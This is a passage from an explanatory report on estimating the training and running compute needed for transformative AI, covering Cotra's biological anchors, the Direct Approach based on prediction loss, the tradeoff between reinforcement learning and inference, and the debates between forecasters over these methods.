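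Combining Ord's ratio with Erdil's rule gives a rough estimate of how much reinforcement learning developers should do. If ten times the reinforcement learning replaces about three times the inference, then β is 1 and α is 0.5, and the cheapest mix has half as much reinforcement learning as lifetime inference. Heavy use can therefore justify a lot of inefficient training. A model that will use 10^27 FLOP in service would justify about 5 × 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning, five times the pretraining compute in the example.

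### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, more inference is often a cheaper way to improve performance than more reinforcement learning. It disputes how precise Ord's ratio is and how long the cost problem lasts.

The ratio depends on slopes estimated from a few points on charts whose horizontal-axis numbers OpenAI had removed. It also reflects early training methods. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI cites, performance improved more than twice as fast with compute under a newer reinforcement learning method than under the one DeepSeek used. Those experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't show that frontier models improved as much. But if the slope doubled, reinforcement learning would be about as efficient as inference, and the 10,000 would fall to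 100.

Reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks that earlier models could not have done with any amount of extra inference. Even so, Epoch AI accepts Ord's point that much of the benefit comes from making good use of longer outputs, which users have to pay for.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of capability falls about five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to solve the same share, at about a third of the total cost because each token was more expensive. At a tenfold yearly decline, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it could cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially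 well on them and can be less reliable elsewhere.

This weakens Ord's argument about a lasting burden more than his argument about the frontier, because the most capable systems at any given time may still be expensive to run, even if last year's abilities are cheap.

Events in 2026 also weakened the idea that longer thinking was the main remaining route to progress. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's own code and below 0.8 for its latest models. Ord has suggested that the way OpenAI measured the loss might have produced the shape of this curve. This is possible because OpenAI tested on a small amount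 of text, but thezvi doubts it. If the curve is right, pretraining is once again a major source of progress, and the exchange between reinforcement learning and inference explains only part of that progress.

### The share of compute going to reinforcement learning

In June 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that spending on reinforcement learning was generally small next to pretraining. By the end of that year, Transformer reported that the two had come to cost about the same. It also cited Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Pretraining with about 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and improving models through reasoning took less compute at the time.

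The clearest figure from 2026 comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports Cursor's disclosure that its Composer 1.5 model took more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining its base model. Cursor had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base. Digital Applied concludes that frontier laboratories in general now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. That goes beyond the evidence, because a company that makes one specialised product has more reason to concentrate on reinforcement learning than one that pretrains a large general model. OpenAI's renewed progress in pretraining also makes it harder to guess the split for the newest models.

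Running cost depends more on the length of the answers than on how the training budget is split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Giving reinforcement learning two thirds of a fixed budget lowers the square-root estimate of FLOP per token by only about 40%, while the number of tokens per task can vary a hundredfold.

### A curve of training and running costs

A capability therefore has no single training requirement. Many combinations of training and running compute can produce it, and a forecaster who gives one number has chosen a point on that curve. On Villalobos and Atkinson's exchange rates, the same performance as the Chinchilla-optimal model for 10^26 FLOP might come from any of these:

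| Approach | Training compute | Running compute per token of final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller training run, many attempts per answer | 10^25 | about 6 × 10^13 |
| Chinchilla-optimal model, one attempt | 10^26 | about 2 × 10^12 |
| Heavily overtrained model, one attempt | 1.6 × 10^27 | about 4 × 10^11 |

Along the tradeoff curve, training and running compute each vary by a factor of more than 100. The ends of the curve are less reliable than the middle, because the figure for making many attempts at a problem comes from programming problems, and the overtrained model would need more text than developers have.

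The right balance between training compute and running cost depends on what the forecast is about. The first system to pass a demanding test may come from a smaller training run than expected, with its developer paying for a huge amount of computation on each problem. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that developers might use such expensive versions internally, for instance to speed up their own AI research, well before they could offer the same ability to the public. Transforming the whole economy requires millions of copies that cost less than the people they work alongside, which favours a larger training run and a model that is cheaper to run.

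Estimates of training requirements are comparable only if they assume similar running costs. Cotra's brain-based approaches set the running cost at the start by fixing how much processing the finished model does each second.

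## Training requirements inferred from brains and evolution

Estimating the compute needed to run a model, and then the compute needed to train it, requires a figure for how much computation the human brain does. Cotra took her figure from Joseph Carlsmith, then a colleague at Open Philanthropy.

### How much processing the brain does

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He used four methods:

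1. *Mechanistic.* Count the operations needed to model the brain's signalling closely enough to reproduce what it does. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a signal reaches each one roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If modelling one signal at one synapse takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
2. *Functional.* Take a part of the brain whose job computers can already do and scale up. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina and got about 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain.
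3. *Limit.* Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's principle. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so if every FLOP erases at least one bit, it cannot perform more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.
4. *Communication.* Compare how much information moves around the brain with how much moves around inside computers. Carlsmith found several problems with this method.

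Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. That is about the peak speed of one H100 chip, but his estimates run from about 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the 10^15 figure covers only running the software, not creating it, and the software need not work like a brain.

### From the brain to a training requirement

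Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, measured a model's computation in FLOP per *subjective second*, the time the model takes to process as much as a person takes in during one second. For a language model, this is the time it takes to process about three or four words. Running a model a thousand times faster than a person takes a thousand times the FLOP/s of running it at human speed, but the same FLOP per subjective second.

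Her formula multiplies three quantities:

training requirement = F × H × S

F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the *horizon length* (the number of subjective seconds of experience behind each training sample), and S is the number of samples. Cotra set F at about 10^16, ten times Carlsmith's figure, to allow for artificial networks being less efficient than brains.

The number of samples depends on the number of parameters, P, so she had to estimate P for a model that runs on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. Neural networks typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. She estimated from human speech, reading speed, reaction times and synapse firing rates that 0.1 to 10 passes per second would be enough. The model would then perform 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second for each parameter. She chose about 30, which gives roughly 3 × 10^14 parameters, similar to the number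 of synapses in the brain.

For the number of samples, she used a rule based on existing models and machine learning theory:

S ≈ 1,700 × P^0.8

With a horizon of one year, the calculation is:

- FLOP per subjective second: F = 10^16
- Parameters: P ≈ 3 × 10^14
- Samples: S ≈ 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14, or about two per parameter
- Horizon: H ≈ 3.2 × 10^7 seconds
- Training requirement: 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP

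Her own median for this case is about 10^38 FLOP, because she combined ranges of values for the inputs instead of multiplying single figures. Multiplying single figures is less accurate for shorter horizons. With a 32-second horizon, it gives 2 × 10^32 FLOP, about twenty times her median.

### How much experience each sample needs

Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. It is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost immediately, while running a company might not give any for years.

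She thought that models trained with short horizons could automate at least 5% of the work people do, such as handling customer service calls or writing routine code. But a model that transforms the economy would probably have to learn unfamiliar jobs as efficiently as people do, and existing training methods were far from producing such a model. GPT-3 had processed about 3,000 years' worth of reading but was still much less useful than a person in almost any language-based job.

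Ajeya Cotra guessed that developers would have to train a model to be good at learning, which researchers call *meta-learning*. She thought evolution had probably selected animals for this ability over generations lasting months or years. If an advantage in learning only shows up over months or years, each training sample might have to be just as long.

She also gave several reasons why the horizon could be much shorter:

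- A person can reward an action that is likely to pay off later without waiting for the result, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth.
- Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together to make long decisions.
- Skills can carry over from short tasks to long ones. A model that learns the rules of arithmetic on small numbers can apply them to large ones.
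- Long-term skills may be simpler and need fewer samples. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20.

If training mixes short and long tasks, the average sample length depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's examples, a fraction q of the samples last one second, the same fraction of the rest last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average sample lasts 15 minutes if q = 0.8 and 4.4 years if q = 0.2. Cotra therefore split the possible averages into three ranges, with boundaries at 17 minutes and 12 days and an upper limit of 32 years.

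### The six anchors

These ranges give three *neural network anchors*. Cotra added three other estimates, two of which are based on the amount of computation done in nature rather than on the formula.

The lifetime estimate starts with a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years, about a billion seconds, for a total of 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 because artificial systems had needed hundreds or thousands of lifetimes of practice, babies probably inherit a head start from evolution, and human-made objects tend to cost far more to produce than their natural counterparts.

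*Genome.* The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, yet it specifies a brain with hundreds of trillions of synapses. This anchor keeps F at 10^16 and uses horizons of 1 to 32 years, but assumes that the model has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Cotra doubted that anyone could design such a compact network soon. She found the genome more useful for estimating how much of an ordinary network's training would need long samples.

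*Evolution.* Nervous systems appeared about 10^16 seconds ago. Most animals since then have been tiny, so Cotra took the nematode, a small worm, as the average ancestor. With 10^21 animals alive at a time and 10^4 FLOP/s each, the total is

10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP

She also ruled out requirements below about 10^23 FLOP, the amount used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. If so little computation had been enough, somebody would probably have trained a transformative model already. She applied the same argument with decreasing force between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

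| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Number of 10^26 FLOP runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 100 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 100,000 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 30 million |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 300 million |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 1 trillion |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 1,000 trillion |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% | – |

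Epoch AI's summary gives 10^32 for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long one, with weights of 15% and 20%. The figures in the table come from Cotra's own text.

The weights are her judgements. She started with the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default and gave an 80% chance that it, or something needing less compute, would work, though she could see how someone might say one in three. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she thought techniques such as human feedback were likely to shorten the horizon by a factor of hundreds or thousands, but less likely to bring it down to seconds.

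The three anchors that require the least compute have a combined weight of 35%, and adding the medium-horizon anchor raises the total to 65%. The median of the combined distribution is therefore around 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP, hundreds of millions of times more than a run of 10^26 FLOP. This estimate assumes 2020 algorithms. Cotra combined it with projections of cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms to get a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI.

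### What the Chinchilla law changes

Cotra chose her rule for training samples two years before DeepMind published the Chinchilla law. Under her rule, which has an exponent of 0.8, a model with twice as many parameters needs 1.74 times as many samples, while under the Chinchilla law it needs twice as many. A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters then needs about 6 × 10^15 samples, roughly nine times as many as under her rule. If nothing else changes, the three neural network anchors rise to about 10^32, 3 × 10^35 and 10^39 FLOP.

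The requirement also becomes more sensitive to the brain estimate, because a larger estimate means both more processing per second and more samples. If Carlsmith's estimate is ten times too low, the requirement rises 63-fold under her rule and 100-fold under the Chinchilla rule.

But DeepMind's experiment also showed that a model with a quarter of the parameters could beat a larger one when it trained on more text. The 2020 models that shaped Cotra's assumptions had trained on little text for their size, so a transformative model might not need as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Under the Chinchilla law, training compute grows with the square of model size, so a model a third of the size would cancel the ninefold increase. The law also comes from experiments on predicting words, and no comparable experiment shows how many samples a model needs when each one lasts a day or a year.

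For ordinary pretraining on text, the formula C = 120N² relates training compute C to parameter count N without an assumption about horizon length. A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would take about 10^31 FLOP to train, which happens to match the median of the short-horizon anchor. Training it would require about 6,000 trillion tokens, twenty times the estimated effective stock of human text. The model would use about 6 × 10^14 FLOP to process or produce each token, over 300 times as much as a Chinchilla-optimal model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

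### Whether brains tell us anything about AI design

The neural network anchors depend on four claims:

- About 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does.
- An artificial system doing the same work would need a similar amount, give or take an order of magnitude or two.
- The training it needs grows predictably with its size and the length of each sample.
- With that much compute, researchers using 2020 methods could train a transformative model within a few years of trying.

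Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the risks of advanced AI, thinks the comparison with the brain is a mistake. The brain uses about 20 watts, he points out, but nobody would predict that the first transformative AI will use 20 watts, because chips and brains use electricity in completely different ways. He argues that they also use computation in completely different ways, so the brain's FLOP/s are no better a guide than its power consumption.

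He also thinks a human-level mind could run on much less computation than the brain uses. Nerve cells are slow and can perform only about 100 sequential steps in the time it takes a person to recognise something. Chips can perform billions of steps in sequence, and a fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one more easily than the reverse. Brains are also about half a million times less energy-efficient than the laws of physics allow, which makes it unlikely that evolution found the best software for them.

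In his view, the compute needed depends mostly on what researchers know. In 1960, simulating evolution might have been the only available way to create a mind. Gradient descent, which trains a model by adjusting each parameter in the direction that reduces error, needs vastly less compute, and later discoveries should lower the requirement again. He gave mixture-of-experts models as an example of a technique that could do this, though he did not expect them to succeed. Developers have since adopted them widely, and they have made each token cheaper.

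The comparison with electricity is weaker than it looks, because a model's loss falls in a regular way as training compute increases, and nothing similar connects a computer's performance to its power consumption. That pattern shows that more compute helps, but it doesn't show that a brain's worth is the right amount.

Comparing AI with animals gives a rough test of Cotra's assumptions, which imply that the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. Karnofsky cites a comparison by Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, who found that AI systems could probably match the most impressive things bees do with about 1,000 times less compute. Bees do many more kinds of things than those systems, so the comparison favors the AI. But if the same factor applied to people, F would be 10^13 and the model would have about 3 × 10^11 parameters.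 Cotra's rule would then put the short-horizon requirement at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than companies already use. Since no model has yet transformed the economy, either the factor is smaller for human abilities or the horizon is longer.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky accepts that new approaches to AI might appear but argues that Yudkowsky is too confident that they will. Karnofsky would not bet on the first transformative systems being well over 100 times as efficient as the brain. By then, deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade, and researchers had taken neural networks seriously for much longer.

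### Whether progress comes from ideas or from compute

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given task every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that this looks wrong when applied to the past, because it implies that researchers using the methods of 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much compute. In 2006, however, researchers had not yet worked out how to train networks with many layers, and extra chips would not have solved that.

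Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe a reply by Carl Shulman, who also researches the future of AI. He argued that new algorithms mostly follow new hardware, because researchers find good methods fairly quickly once they have enough compute to try them. On that view, researchers didn't perfect deep networks in 2006 partly because they couldn't afford to experiment with large ones. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that if cheap compute leads to breakthroughs, compute-based forecasts like the anchors already include much of their effect.

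Yudkowsky also doubted that 2020 methods would work at any scale. He suspected that GPT-3's design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design would probably work. Later models have gone far beyond GPT-4 with much less than a brain-sized training run, which is evidence against an early plateau. But reinforcement learning produced part of that improvement, so the improvement also fits Yudkowsky's expectation that developers would find other methods.

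### Setting a bound without pinpointing an answer

Karnofsky agrees that developers are unlikely to build transformative AI through one enormous training run, as the anchors describe, but he defends the calculation as a soft upper bound. If a crude method would work with 10^35 FLOP, somebody will probably have used it, or a method that needs less compute, by the time that much compute is affordable.

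Reading the estimate as an upper bound answers much of Yudkowsky's criticism, because an upper bound allows for a new, more efficient design that would lower the requirement. In his essay, Yudkowsky has an imaginary representative of Open Philanthropy raise a similar objection, asking how the estimate can be both uninformative and predictably too high. He concedes that there is "some justice" in this. He then separates the two claims, saying that the biological estimate reveals very little and that he expects transformative AI sooner for other reasons.

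The 10^35 FLOP bound still holds only if the crude method works. It fails if models cannot learn some crucial skill from any amount of trial and error, or if nobody can build an environment for practising it. The 10% probability that Cotra assigns to requirements above every anchor covers only part of this risk, because it concerns compute and assumes that the necessary data and environments exist.

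Cotra accepted that routes that need less compute tend to make her figures too high, but she treated the results as a rough central estimate rather than an upper bound because other factors push in the opposite direction. Using the middle of her distribution as the expected requirement therefore assumes that these two kinds of error roughly cancel out, an assumption that Karnofsky's use of the anchors doesn't need.

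Yudkowsky also complained that forecasters always seem to predict human-level AI about 30 years ahead, an observation he credits to the writer Charles Platt. Moravec, for example, had expected it around 2010. Karnofsky replied that Moravec's 1988 prediction of 2010 to 2020 was impressive for a technology nobody knew how to build, and much better than the common assumption that it was far off. The resemblance to earlier forecasts therefore doesn't show that Cotra's method is wrong. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by Astral Codex Ten, credits her with foreseeing the importance of scale but no longer finds her dates plausible.

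### Criticisms of the evolution anchor

The evolution anchor matters most for the upper bound because it requires the most compute of any route to human intelligence that Cotra considered. It counts only the activity of nervous systems. Ahuja and Schmidt collected objections that this leaves out much of what evolution needed, including an environment for the animals to live in.

Jennifer Lin, one of the critics they review, argued that rerunning evolution would require a complex environment, simulated bodies and a way to search through possible brain designs. She did not estimate how much extra compute this would take. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, suggested using existing simulations as a guide. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, while the hardware for a detailed simulation of the atmosphere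 would take 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to the estimate of 10^41 FLOP for evolution.

The answer is completely different if the simulation has to include every atom. A blogger called Meandering Moose assumed one FLOP per second for each atom in 10^10 people, then multiplied by a million for other living things and the environment. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to

10^10 × 10^28 × 10^6 × 10^16 = 10^60 FLOP

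Ahuja and Schmidt think that one FLOP is probably far too little to simulate an atom, but also that not every atom in every person necessarily mattered for the evolution of intelligence. Simulating a world atom by atom would take more than 30 orders of magnitude more compute than simulating one at Minecraft's level of detail, and nobody knows how detailed the world would have to be for intelligence to evolve.

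Ege Erdil started from energy to avoid the question of how detailed a simulation of evolution would need to be. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year, and Landauer's principle limits how many bits that energy could erase. He then reduced this limit heavily because real processes are much less efficient, each FLOP erases many bits, and most sunlight has nothing to do with evolution. This left about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years, which is 10,000 times Cotra's figure.

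Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the energy that a human body or brain uses per operation. They reasoned that the result should still be too high, because people process information more efficiently than the average patch of sunlit ground. Their upper bounds were about 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the body's energy use and 6 × 10^40 using the brain's, slightly below Cotra's figure. Their best guesses were about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

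These figures depend heavily on how much sunlight the calculation excludes. If a body uses about 100 watts and its brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, converting all the energy in Erdil's calculation at that rate would give about 4 × 10^46 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt themselves warn that turning sunlight into FLOP "might be fundamentally flawed".

Another objection is that intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck. People can only exist on planets where intelligence evolved, so its appearance here does not show that it was likely. If it depended on several improbable steps, rerunning evolution might take many attempts. Erdil estimated that this could raise the compute requirement by up to six orders of magnitude, but perhaps not at all if the important abilities all appeared within the last 10 million years.

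All these objections except the lower energy estimates raise the figure or leave it unchanged. But evolution is a very inefficient way to search, and evidence from AI suggests that training needs far less compute. On Cotra's figures, the animals alive at any moment performed about 10^25 FLOP per second, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP equals about ten seconds of evolution. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, models trained with that much compute would be about as capable as the earliest animals with nerve cells. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, would therefore cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%.

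Moving the evolution anchor from 10^41 to 10^45 FLOP would barely affect the middle of Cotra's distribution, which is at least six orders of magnitude lower. But it would weaken the case that even an extremely inefficient method would become affordable this century.

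## Training requirements inferred from prediction loss

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) introduced a method that forecasters call the Direct Approach. It is based on how well a model would have to predict human writing before it could do human work, rather than on comparisons with brains or evolution. Barnett and Besiroglu, who both worked at Epoch AI, objected that Cotra's anchors have many free variables and spread the answer over more than 20 orders of magnitude. They also pointed out that such methods usually predict only the arrival of human-level AI, so forecasters can't first check them against smaller milestones.

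Their argument has four steps:

1. A model's loss shows how far its text departs from human text.
2. The size of that gap determines how many tokens a judge has to read to tell whether a person or the model is writing.
3. If a judge cannot tell them apart over a passage as long as a task, the model can do the task.
4. The Chinchilla formula gives the training compute at which the loss is low enough.

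### From loss to the length of a passage

A model's *excess loss* is L − E, the amount by which its loss L exceeds the floor E in the Chinchilla formula. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over human text of ln(p/q), where p is the true probability of the next token and q is the probability the model gave it.

An ideal judge knows p and q for every token and starts with even odds that a person or the model is writing. If people would write the next token 50% of the time and the model would write it 40% of the time, seeing it multiplies the odds that a person is writing by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. Some tokens lower the odds, but when a person is writing, each token raises the log of the odds by the excess loss on average.

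To be 90% confident, the judge needs odds of nine to one, and ln 9 is about 2.2. A judge who stops at 90% confidence is wrong one time in ten, so the average evidence at the stopping point is (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.2, or 1.76. The expected length is therefore

tokens ≈ 1.76 / (L − E)

Barnett and Besiroglu used the original Chinchilla constants, which give the best possible run of 10^26 FLOP an excess loss of 0.109. At that loss, an ideal judge needs only about 16 tokens, or a dozen words.

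Excess loss falls with compute C as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is C^(−0.154) with the original exponents, so the passage length grows as C^0.154. Ten times the compute makes the passage 10^0.154 ≈ 1.4 times as long, and making it ten times as long takes about three million times the compute.

The derivation assumes that the statistics of language stay the same throughout a text and that evidence averages out over long stretches. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that this is an approximation, since a word can depend on words arbitrarily far back.

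Developers measure loss on text that people wrote, so it determines how quickly a judge recognises a person. When the model is writing, the judge gains evidence at a rate given by the divergence in the other direction, from the model's text to the human's, which loss does not determine. If a model sometimes drifts into passages no person would write, a judge could identify it much sooner than its loss suggests.

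### Allowing for human judges

Nobody knows the exact probability of every word, so a real expert needs more text than the ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people gather the same evidence more slowly than the ideal judge by a constant factor, the *slowdown*. A judge with a slowdown of 50 needs 50 times as many tokens on average. The same factor can also describe a judge who notices only a fraction of the clues, like someone who looks for odd artefacts in an AI-generated image and ignores the individual pixels.

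| Training compute (FLOP) | Excess loss, original constants | Tokens for an ideal judge | Tokens for a judge with a slowdown of 50 | The same judge, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0.109 | 16 | 800 | 1,400 |
| 10^28 | 0.054 | 33 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 10^30 | 0.027 | 66 | 3,300 | 7,200 |
| 10^35 | 0.0045 | 390 | 19,000 | 56,000 |
| 10^40 | 0.0008 | 2,300 | 114,000 | 440,000 |

The training requirement is very sensitive to the assumed slowdown because compute has only a weak effect on length. If the true slowdown is half the assumed one, the requirement rises about 90-fold.

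Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor, which is how many times more words a human judge needs than an ideal one. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and signal when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would be rewarded for speed and for being right about nine times in ten. Researchers can calculate how many words an ideal judge would need and compare that with the volunteers' results. Running the experiment on several kinds of text would also show whether the factor is constant.

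### How long a passage has to be

The third step requires a length for the task. Barnett and Besiroglu call the number of samples a judge needs to tell a model from a human the model's *k-performance*. In their example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a chess program from another grandmaster. Most games end sooner, so the grandmaster could rarely tell them apart within one game, and the program probably plays at about grandmaster level.

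The length over which a model must stay convincing is easy to guess for some work. For writing scientific papers, it is about the length of a paper. Transforming the economy has no such natural length, and Barnett and Besiroglu regard this as their largest uncertainty. They averaged estimates from colleagues at Epoch AI, which gave 15th-to-85th percentile ranges of about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length and 10 to 290 for the slowdown.

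The middle of those ranges is a passage of 21,000 tokens and a slowdown of about 53. That combination requires an excess loss of 0.0045, which the original formula reaches at about 10^35 FLOP, a billion times the example run of 10^26 and close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. The ends of the ranges give very different answers:

| Passage length | Judge with a slowdown of 10 | Judge with a slowdown of 290 |
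|---|---|---|
| 3,100 tokens | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 142,000 tokens | 2 × 10^45 FLOP | 5 × 10^35 FLOP |

The middle 90% of the full distribution runs from below 10^24 to above 10^46 FLOP, so the method is no more precise than the one it was meant to improve on. Its advantage is that experiments could narrow the range. Besides measuring the slowdown, researchers could apply the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, then compare its predictions with the compute that programs needed to master them.

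About 7% of the distribution lies below 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run when Barnett and Besiroglu wrote. Since that run had not produced transformative AI, they had to lower the probability of small requirements. They assumed that every past run had some chance of producing transformative AI, and that the chance rose with the run's compute, then updated on the fact that none had. They chose this over deleting everything below 10^25 FLOP, which would have left a slightly larger run looking as likely to succeed as before.

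The corrected Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu later helped work out, change the result more than this adjustment does. With them, the excess loss of a 10^26 FLOP run is 0.063 instead of 0.109, and ten times the compute multiplies the passage's length by 1.5 instead of 1.4. The requirement for the middle case falls by a factor of about 400, to about 3 × 10^32 FLOP.

Existing text would not be enough even for that run, which would need about 30,000 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the estimated effective stock. The model would use about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per token, 1,700 times as much as a Chinchilla-optimal model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Processing text at human reading speed would take roughly 15 times Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's compute.

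### Why the result is an upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu describe their figures as a soft upper bound because imitating people is harder than matching their abilities. A model that is indistinguishable from a competent person must be competent, but a model can also be competent without passing for a person. For example, a program can play Go extremely well in a style that nobody would mistake for a person's. The calculated compute would therefore be enough to train a model by imitation, but some other method might need far less.

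The bound is uncertain partly because it extrapolates the Chinchilla law far beyond the training runs used to fit it. With the original constants, the middle case requires more than ten orders of magnitude more compute than the largest of those runs. Barnett and Besiroglu also warn that the law might have the wrong functional form.

The third step can also fail, because a model that perfectly imitates its training text is as good as the people who wrote it, and much of the web is written by people with no special skill in the subject. Training a model to write like good engineers requires enough text by good engineers.

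The calculation gives a lower training requirement when the judge is slower to spot differences, but a proof with a subtle mistake is still wrong if an expert overlooks the mistake. The method could therefore underestimate the training needed for work where mistakes are hard to see. Assuming an ideal judge would avoid this problem, but the requirement would be far higher, at about 10^42 FLOP for a passage of 21,000 tokens with the refitted constants.

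### OpenAI's loss curve

When Barnett and Besiroglu wrote, leading developers rarely published the loss of their models, so outsiders could not compare it with what the models could do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, released the company's figures back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. He connects levels of loss with particular abilities:

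| Loss | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | Model from 2026 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | Not yet trained | Further "transformative capabilities" |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before the model with a loss of 0.76 began to solve important ones. Pachocki emphasises that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and he does not say what he expects at 0.68 to 0.70. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November.

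An earlier paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), found that models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on later tests, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. The Direct Approach relies on this relationship because it treats loss as the only thing that matters about a model. But the models in the study shared a design and a type of training text, and differed only in scale.

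The mathematics results give a rough check on the bound. A research paper often runs to 20,000 tokens or more, about the length in Barnett and Besiroglu's middle case. Even with the refitted constants, the method gives an estimate of around 3 × 10^32 FLOP for that length. Epoch AI's figure is 200,000 GPUs for a run of 10^27 FLOP, so the larger run would occupy some 60 billion GPUs for the same length of time, far more than exist. Models reached this level in mathematics with a tiny fraction of that compute, so the upper bound held but was extremely loose.

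Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference. It rewards a proof for being correct, whether or not it reads like human work, and a reasoning model can try many approaches and discard the failures. The Direct Approach doesn't account for either.

### The unknown floor

The Direct Approach depends on the distance between a model's loss, L, and the floor, E, and nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code. Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his measure. As loss approaches the floor, he expects each improvement to get smaller and to correspond to a larger gain in intelligence. The Direct Approach implies the same pattern, because passage length is proportional to 1/(L − E).

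OpenAI expects to reach 0.68, so the floor must be lower than that. The same fall in loss, from GPT-4's 0.91 to the unreleased model's 0.732, means very different things depending on how much lower:

| Assumed floor | Growth in passage length | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 times | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 24 times |
| 0.65 | 3.2 times | 650 times |

The last column uses the refitted Chinchilla exponent, which comes from general text and may not hold for code. Still, the whole curve could represent anywhere from a few times to several hundred times more compute. Forecasters using these figures to estimate how close models are to a required loss first need an estimate of the loss floor, and fitted floors are among the least reliable results of scaling studies.

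### Equal loss and unequal ability

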